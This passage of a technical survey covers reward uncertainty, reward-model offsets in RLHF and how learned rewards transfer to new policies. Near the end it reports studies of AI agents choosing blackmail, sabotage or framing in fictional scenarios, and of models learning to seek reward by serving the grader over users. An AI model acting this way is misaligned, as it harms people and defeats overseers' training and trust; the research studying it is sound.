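Suppose the reference policy is servicing every week, which was optimal in the source. Relative to it, never servicing could lose 5 and servicing in a quarter of weeks could lose 3.75, both under w = 0. The rule therefore leads to servicing every week. The three rules lead to three different policies from the same three rewards.

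The owner leaves the reference policy only for one that is better under every sampled reward. If the true reward is in the sample, the owner never does worse than the reference, but the result depends heavily on which reference is chosen. If the reference is never servicing, the rule leads to never servicing. The rule suits someone who already has an acceptable fallback. It is also easier to compute than the smallest worst loss. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that finding a policy's worst reward is efficient when linear inequalities define the set of rewards.

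Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in "Lavaland", a grid where a robot had to reach a target. The training map had only dirt and grass around the target, while 5% of the test map was lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through the lava, while the cautious robot usually avoided it. The cautious robot also did better when two sensors that had agreed in training gave conflicting readings, with one giving similar readings for lava and the target. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first assigned every square to a known type of terrain, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

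They got the best results using the average features from training as the reference. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, and expect the best reference to vary. In the machine example, comparing each policy with weekly servicing in the source leads to never servicing. They also warn that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid good things, such as a giant pot of gold.

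### Reporting an interval

An analyst who has to advise someone else can report the whole range of predictions and leave the choice to them. Kalouptsidi and colleagues do this for dynamic discrete choice models. If f(r) is the prediction under reward r, the ends of the interval are

$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} f(r) \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} f(r)$$

An analyst can narrow 𝓡 with mild assumptions, for example that costs are not negative. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that every value between the ends is possible if f is continuous, and show how to calculate confidence intervals that account for limited data.

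If w can be anything from 0 to 20, a soft-optimal owner with λ = 1 will service the machine in 5% to 73% of weeks in the target. The gain from servicing every week instead of never is between −15 and 5. As *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) notes, an interval that includes both signs leaves the choice of policy ambiguous even with unlimited data. But if an invoice shows that a service costs at least 1, then w is at least 5 and servicing is never better than skipping, so the observer can safely choose never to service, even without knowing w.

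Kalouptsidi and colleagues applied the method to export subsidies, using data on 64 Colombian knitting mills from 1981 to 1991. In an earlier study, Das, Roberts and Tybout had assumed that a firm gets nothing when it stops exporting. They found that subsidising export revenue brought in the most exports per peso, followed by subsidising firms' fixed costs and then their entry costs. The table gives the estimated pesos of extra export revenue per peso of subsidy under weaker assumptions, with each row adding to the assumptions in the row above.

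| Assumptions | Revenue subsidy | Fixed-cost subsidy | Entry-cost subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and entry costs are not negative | 15.1 | 11.6 to 17.1 | 6.1 to 13.2 |
| Entry costs more than one period's profit but pays off in the long run; profits rise with demand | 15.1 | 11.7 to 13.3 | 7.9 to 12.9 |
| The scrap value is the same in every state | 15.1 | 11.9 to 12.6 | 8.9 to 9.4 |

The revenue subsidy has a single estimate because it adds a known amount to the firm's reward. A government that only wants the best of the three can stop at the second row, where the revenue subsidy already comes first. Ranking the other two requires the assumption about scrap values. Because of sampling error, however, the data don't firmly establish that the revenue subsidy is best. Under the second row's assumptions, its 90% confidence interval is 13.5 to 18.0, which overlaps the fixed-cost subsidy's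 interval of 11.0 to 14.7.

### Deciding whether to ask

If the observer can ask the owner a question, it is worth asking only if the answer could change the policy. The most that an answer can be worth, on average, is

$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}(r)\Big] - \max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_r\big[V^{\pi}(r)\big]$$

The first term is the expected reward when the observer learns r before choosing, and the second is the expected reward when the observer chooses without learning r. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that the difference is never negative. It is zero if one policy is optimal under every reward that fits.

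With equal weights on the three rewards, an observer who doesn't ask will never service the machine, at an average loss of 1.67. Asking "Would you still pay for this less effective service?" eliminates this loss, so the question is worth asking if it costs the owner less than 1.67. If the owner says no, w could still be 10 or 20, but the observer doesn't need to know which, because both lead to the same policy. In the earlier target where servicing fails only 2% of the time, no question about w is worth asking, because servicing is the best policy under all three rewards.

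*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents an algorithm that picks the queries that best reveal the difference in return between policies that might be optimal, since reducing uncertainty about the reward in general can waste queries. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that asking about the reward of something is pointless if it will happen whatever the agent does.

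The value of a question also depends on the rule used to choose a policy. Learning only whether w is 20 has no value for an observer who minimises the average loss, because never servicing remains a best choice whatever the answer. For an observer who limits the worst loss, ruling out w = 20 lowers the guaranteed maximum loss from 3.75 to 2.5.

Acting first and letting the person object sometimes loses less than asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the value of asking with the value of acting and perhaps receiving a correction. If the owner would notice an unwanted plan after one week, skipping a service loses 1 if w is 0, or 0.33 on average. Asking is then no longer worthwhile if it loses more than 0.33, ignoring the trouble of correcting the plan.

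If a reward will have many uses, it is better to ask more questions than a single target requires. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, wanted weights that would still apply when the supply of donors or medical practice changed. They therefore asked each person about 40 questions comparing hypothetical outcomes of the whole transplant system, including outcomes that no current policy could achieve. Judged by the combined weights, the policy they optimised achieved 95% of what was possible with hindsight, compared with 66% for the current US policy.

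### When the true reward is missing

None of these rules protects an observer who has already excluded the true reward, for instance by using a wrong model of the demonstrator. Suppose the observer of the machine assumes that w is at most 4, when it is really 10. Servicing every week is then optimal under every reward in the set, but its actual loss is 5. The observer calculates that the worst loss and the average loss are both zero, finds only positive numbers in the interval for the gain from servicing, and sees no question worth asking.

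A wide set makes this mistake less likely, but it also makes the worst-case rule more cautious and the average more dependent on how the rewards are weighted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a case where widening the range of feature weights wouldn't help. If the robot sees terrain only as red, green and blue values, a weighted sum of the three probably can't represent what the designer wants, whatever the weights. When a mistake would be serious, it may therefore be worth asking the owner about the planned policy even if the calculated value of asking is zero, because the answer could contradict every reward in the set.

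## Applying the results to reward models for language models

Developers of language models usually learn a reward by asking people, or another language model, which of two responses to a prompt is better, and training a reward model to predict the answers. They then train a language model, the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers often reuse the reward model for a newer policy or a different kind of task, and some teams download one that someone else trained.

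For a language model, the state is the prompt or the conversation so far, and the action is the response. The dynamics are the reactions of users and tools, which become part of the next prompt. A new deployment can change all of these. Customers may ask different follow-up questions than the people who supplied the comparisons did, a coding tool may return error messages that never came up in chat, and a stronger policy may write responses unlike any that the raters saw.

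### A free number for every prompt

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, use the standard Bradley–Terry formula for the probability that a rater prefers response y₁ to y₂ after prompt x:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\big)}$$

The probability that raters prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. A difference of 0.5 means that raters prefer the better response 62% of the time, and a difference of 1 means 73%. Adding any number b(x) to the scores of all responses to x leaves these differences unchanged, so no number of comparisons between responses to the same prompt can determine b(x). The training loss doesn't depend on b(x), so its value in a trained network is a by-product of the initial weights and of what the network learned from other comparisons.

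Soft-optimal behaviour also leaves one number per state undetermined, but that number enters the reward as potential shaping, which cancels along a trajectory. The offset b(x) does not cancel, so it acts as a bonus for reaching prompt x. It can do more harm because it can change the best policy even if the environment stays the same.

The bonus has no effect if the conversation ends after one response, because the policy doesn't choose the prompt. RLHF usually maximises the score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point π_ref. The best policy for a single response is then

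$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding b(x) to the scores multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, which leaves the policy unchanged.

Now suppose the response affects the next prompt. A user asks for help with a program. Answer A fixes it and has a true reward of 1, while answer B fixes only part of it and has a true reward of 0.5. After A the user asks about something else, and after B the user reports another error. The best reply to either follow-up has a true reward of 1, so without discounting, the true total is 2 for A and 1.5 for B. Suppose the reward model's offset is 0 on the follow-up to A and 3 on the follow-up to B. The learned total is then still 2 for A but 0.5 + 1 + 3 = 4.5 for B, so a policy trained on these totals learns to give the partial fix.

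The choice flips whenever the offset after B exceeds the offset after A by more than 0.5, even though the reward model ranks every pair of responses to the same prompt correctly. The model would get a perfect score on a benchmark like RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models can pick out good responses from several to the same prompt.

### Which ways of using the scores avoid the problem

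The offsets cancel when the scores are used only to compare responses to the same prompt.

| How the scores are used | Do the offsets matter? |
|---|---|
| Training on one response to each prompt from a fixed list | No |
| Choosing the best of several responses to one prompt | No |
| Training on the next response in recorded conversations, with each response scored separately | No, but training ignores where the response leads |
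| Giving a whole conversation one score, learned by comparing conversations with the same opening prompt | No |
| Adding up a score for each turn of a live conversation | Yes |
| Keeping only the responses, across many prompts, that score above a cut-off | Yes |

Some common training algorithms, such as RLOO and GRPO, sample several responses to a prompt and subtract an average of their scores. This removes the offset exactly for single responses. With live conversations, subtracting the average total of several conversations removes only the shared opening prompt's offset, because their follow-ups differ. Subtracting an average at every turn would remove all the offsets, but also any real difference in how good it is to have reached each prompt. For example, if the partial fix left the user frustrated, that loss could disappear from the second turn's scores.

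Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, deals with the offset in another way. Solving the formula for the best policy gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so the comparisons don't determine it, and DPO leaves it out. The remaining reward is the counterpart of λ log π, the cloned policy written as a reward. Optimizing the sum of this reward over a conversation, with the same KL penalty, never makes the policy steer towards prompts that happen to have a high offset, but it also doesn't make the policy adapt when users start reacting differently.

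Absolute labels are a more informative remedy. A reward model that predicts the probability that an answer is correct has no free offset, because 0.9 means the same for every prompt. Comparing responses to different prompts also helps, because each comparison reveals the difference between two prompts' offsets. In the example, raters would be equally divided between the best replies to the two follow-ups, while the reward model predicts that 95% would choose the one after B. With n prompts, n − 1 comparisons that link them all leave only one constant unknown, if enough raters make each comparison to estimate the probability accurately. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends comparing across prompts because the two responses tend to differ more in quality, which makes the labels more reliable.

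Raters would have to judge which conversation they would rather have reached at this point, though, and they may instead judge which reply responds better to its own prompt. The remaining constant can matter too, because a policy may be able to prolong a conversation. If every response scores 1 too high, the policy can raise its total score by spreading an answer over extra turns. If raters already take into account where a response leads, adding up the scores counts the future twice, much as when a learner treats an advantage as a reward.

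### A stronger policy as a larger action set

A stronger policy doesn't formally have more actions, because any language model can in principle produce any text. But if the models that supplied the comparisons almost never wrote a certain kind of response, raters have not judged it, and it is effectively a new action for the reward model. As explained earlier, a new action is safe only if it combines old ones in a particular way, and there is no reason to expect a new kind of response to do so. Its score depends on how the network generalises. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the mismatch between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's responses. It notes that stronger optimisation takes the policy further from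 the responses that people labelled.

The KL penalty can fail to prevent this. Suppose that π_ref gives some bad response with probability one in a million, and that the reward model scores it 1 higher than all other responses, which have equal scores. Malik and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their training experiments. With that value, the formula multiplies the odds of the bad response by exp(20), or about 485 million, so the best policy gives it 99.8% of the time. If the reward model scores it only 0.5 higher, the best policy gives it about 2% of the time. Training normally stops long before it reaches the best policy, which provides some protection. Sampling 16 responses from π_ref and keeping the one with the highest score would instead select the bad response for about one in 60,000 prompts.

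### How far the theorems reach

The result about offsets follows from the formula for the data, so it holds for any reward model trained on comparisons within prompts, including a neural network. It shows which offsets the data permit, but not which ones a network will learn. A network uses the same weights for all prompts, so two similar prompts will probably get similar offsets, and a gap of 3 between them may be rare. None of the experiments described below measured the offsets.

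Other results apply less directly. The rank condition requires a table of the probabilities of moving between states, which no one could write down for conversations. The identification theorems also assume that the observer knows how often each action occurs in each state, but almost every long response in a dataset occurs only once.

The raters may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula either. If they judge more carefully after some prompts than others, the reward model will exaggerate the differences between responses to those prompts. The ranking of responses to each prompt stays the same, but a policy trained to maximize the total score over several turns will give some turns too much weight. Disagreement between raters causes a similar problem. The reward model scores A 1 point higher than B whether every rater slightly prefers A and chooses it 73% of the time, or 73% of raters strongly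 prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B.

For most practical questions about transfer, developers therefore have to rely on experiments.

### The same reward model with different policies

Malik and colleagues tested reward models on a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model had to pick the one good response out of four. To check whether the scores predicted usefulness in practice, they had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses from a fixed policy. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose.

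The results were different when they used 17 of the reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests before RLHF. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results, close to the 60.3 of a model trained with DPO. But the policy did significantly worse if the reward model was trained from a different starting model than the policy, or on prompts from a different collection. A different starting model lowered performance the most, and several reward models with top benchmark scores hardly improved the policy.

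One group of reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as Tulu 3 and differs only in its later training. The experiment doesn't show why this difference mattered so much. One possible reason is that training can push the policy toward responses that a reward model overrates, while a choice among 16 ordinary responses rarely includes one. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a good reward model's recipe to train a new one for their own policy. An earlier benchmark paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found a negative correlation between the best reward models' scores on the first RewardBench and their results in RLHF.

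A reward model can also be accurate but train a policy badly because its scores are too close together. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study *reward variance*, which is how much the scores differ among the responses a policy is likely to give to a prompt. When the scores hardly differ, training has little to reinforce. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by 10.

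The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to an excellent response that policy 1 sometimes writes and policy 2 almost never does, and another reward model does the same with the policies swapped. Each reward model then trains one policy quickly and the other extremely slowly. Razin and colleagues prove this for tabular policies, which have a separate adjustable number for every response. Their bound on training time also covers ordinary language models, but like the other theorems, it assumes exact gradients, which developers can only estimate from samples.

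The experiments tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using a separate reward model as the "true" reward. They used several reward models trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. They also included a perfectly accurate reward with low variance, made by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows some of the rewards, all adjusted to a common scale.

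| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on the dataset's responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned rewards raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. The second correlation is negative partly because the comparison included a perfectly accurate reward designed to train slowly. With longer training,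 policies trained on learned rewards stopped improving sooner than those trained on the true reward, and some got worse, so accuracy still affects the final policy.

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed by policy. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it increased its own scores the most but did not lead to a higher true reward.

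The earlier definition of transfer loss assumes that the new policy is optimal for the learned reward. Razin and colleagues' results show that a reward with a small transfer loss may still be a poor choice if the policy can't get near that optimum in the available time. Variance and accuracy both compare responses to the same prompt, so, like benchmark scores, they can't reveal a bad offset.

Recent experiments with language models as judges similarly show that a judge that is more accurate on a test set can train a worse policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set, but the immediate judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. In another comparison, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy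 than a later, more accurate version of itself. The paper says the results are consistent with reasoning judges generalizing worse to the policy's new responses, but it did not isolate the cause. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, and a third learned model decided which policy was better.

A reward model can stay accurate when the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge on answers from four models so that its scores matched the probability that an answer was correct, then froze it and used it to train a fifth model, Qwen3-1.7B. Over the 25,600 answers sampled in each run, the judge's probabilities kept tracking the policy's true accuracy. The average reward never exceeded that accuracy, so the policy had not learned to earn undeserved reward. Because the answers were either right or wrong and the policy was a small model, the result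 doesn't show whether the method would work for open-ended responses or for a policy more capable than the models used for calibration.

### From chat to tools

Giving a language model tools can change all parts of its environment at once, since the model has new actions, sees new kinds of text and influences what happens next. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent in fictional scenarios where it could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The model did so in 22% of cases. Nearly all of the safety training for that generation of Claude models had consisted of chat without tools.

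They tried fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations. When another language model selected the examples, the misconduct rate fell only to 15%. Selecting them with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF gave an even worse result. They believe the preference model was poorly calibrated about what good behaviour looks like for an agent.

Benchmarks for such settings are fairly new. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) introduces one in which reward models compare whole trajectories of a tool-using agent, including how consistently it plans, how it recovers from errors and whether it refuses well. The paper also cites an earlier benchmark on which many reward models got substantially worse as their inputs grew longer. Comparing whole trajectories suits agents because the judgement covers the consequences of early steps. However, it can't show which step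 deserves the credit, and a developer needs to know that to score steps separately.

Before reusing a reward model, a developer can sample responses from the new policy in the new setting, have people compare them, and check the reward model's predictions against their judgments. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends monitoring accuracy and calibration on such comparisons during training, along with the distance from the starting policy and examples with extreme scores. If the policy will act over several turns, the check should include comparisons between different follow-ups.

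### Whether varied training narrows what a model learns

Observing a demonstrator in several environments can rule out rewards that fit only one of them. Training a language model in varied environments is only analogous, because training adjusts the policy directly and nobody infers a reward from the model's behaviour. But as with observing a demonstrator in one environment, training a model in one setting may not determine how it will act elsewhere.

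*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) constructed an extreme case. The researchers used two sets of questions that were identical apart from a label. They first fine-tuned a model to mix two policies, one that answered well only on the first set and one that answered well only on the second. They then used reinforcement learning on one set only. With the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, accuracy on that set rose from 46% to 92%, while accuracy on the other fell from 44% to zero. The reward had selected a policy that was good only on the set used in reinforcement learning. Including both sets would have exposed this, because each policy would have failed on half the questions. The researchers built the two policies into the model deliberately, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

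A model's earlier training can also determine how it generalises. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing different specifications of how a model should behave, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models adopted different values, so the fine-tuning data were compatible with more than one set of values, much as one demonstrator's behaviour is compatible with more than one reward.

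Kutasov and colleagues looked for training data that would generalise beyond the tests. They found that examples resembling the tests worked much better if the responses explained the ethical reasons for the choice. Training on these examples cut misconduct to about 3%, or 1% with 85 million tokens. They got the same improvement from only 3 million tokens of ordinary chats in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader audit.

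Variety only partly explains this result. The researchers had Claude rewrite every piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, only slightly below the original 22%. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered more than how much the data differed from the tests.

They also tested variety more directly by adding tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to simple chat environments for reinforcement learning. The users' requests stayed the same and the tools were never useful. Mixing in these environments gave a small but significant improvement on the agent tests. The model may have learned that its usual standards still apply when tools are present. The gain probably didn't come from ruling out rival goals in the way the rank condition describes, since the tools didn't change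 what a good response was.

OpenAI has also reported broad effects from narrow training. Its researchers used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to strengthen traits such as acknowledging uncertainty and staying open to correction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the better behaviour carried over to other domains.

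### Variety and reward-seeking

Varied training may also encourage a model to seek reward for its own sake. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed total amount of training, more variety favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

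A simple calculation shows why. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the spread of traits with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, a small training step of size η changes the share p of responses that have a trait by

$$\Delta p \approx \eta\, p(1-p)\, d$$

where d is how much higher those responses score on average. Suppose 10% of responses show a certain habit and score 0.2 higher in every environment. The share then grows by 0.018η per step. If the habit pays off in only one of 100 equally common environments and makes no difference in the others, the growth averages 0.00018η. Variety therefore weakens the pressure towards narrow habits but not towards anything that pays everywhere. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely matched the changes they measured in language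 models, including changes in traits that the reward did not target.

Doing what the user wants also earns a high reward in every environment where the grader is right. It differs from reward-seeking only where the grader is wrong, and there the training reward favours reward-seeking. Adding more environments can't reverse this, because a policy that always does what the grader rewards scores at least as high in each of them. Fixing this requires better graders or some influence other than the reward. Kutasov and colleagues likewise don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards in environments that encourage it.

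*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very unlikely at the start. The toy model assumes that reward-seeking works in every environment from the beginning, so the conclusion may not hold for a policy that is bad at predicting what its grader will reward.

The evidence on real models is mixed and doesn't yet test whether the variety of training environments matters. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI used synthetic documents to teach versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning that their grader and another authority, such as their users, wanted different things. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same test to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before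 and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both studies compared different amounts of training. To test the prediction about variety, researchers would need to train copies of one model for the same length of time, some on few environments and others on many.
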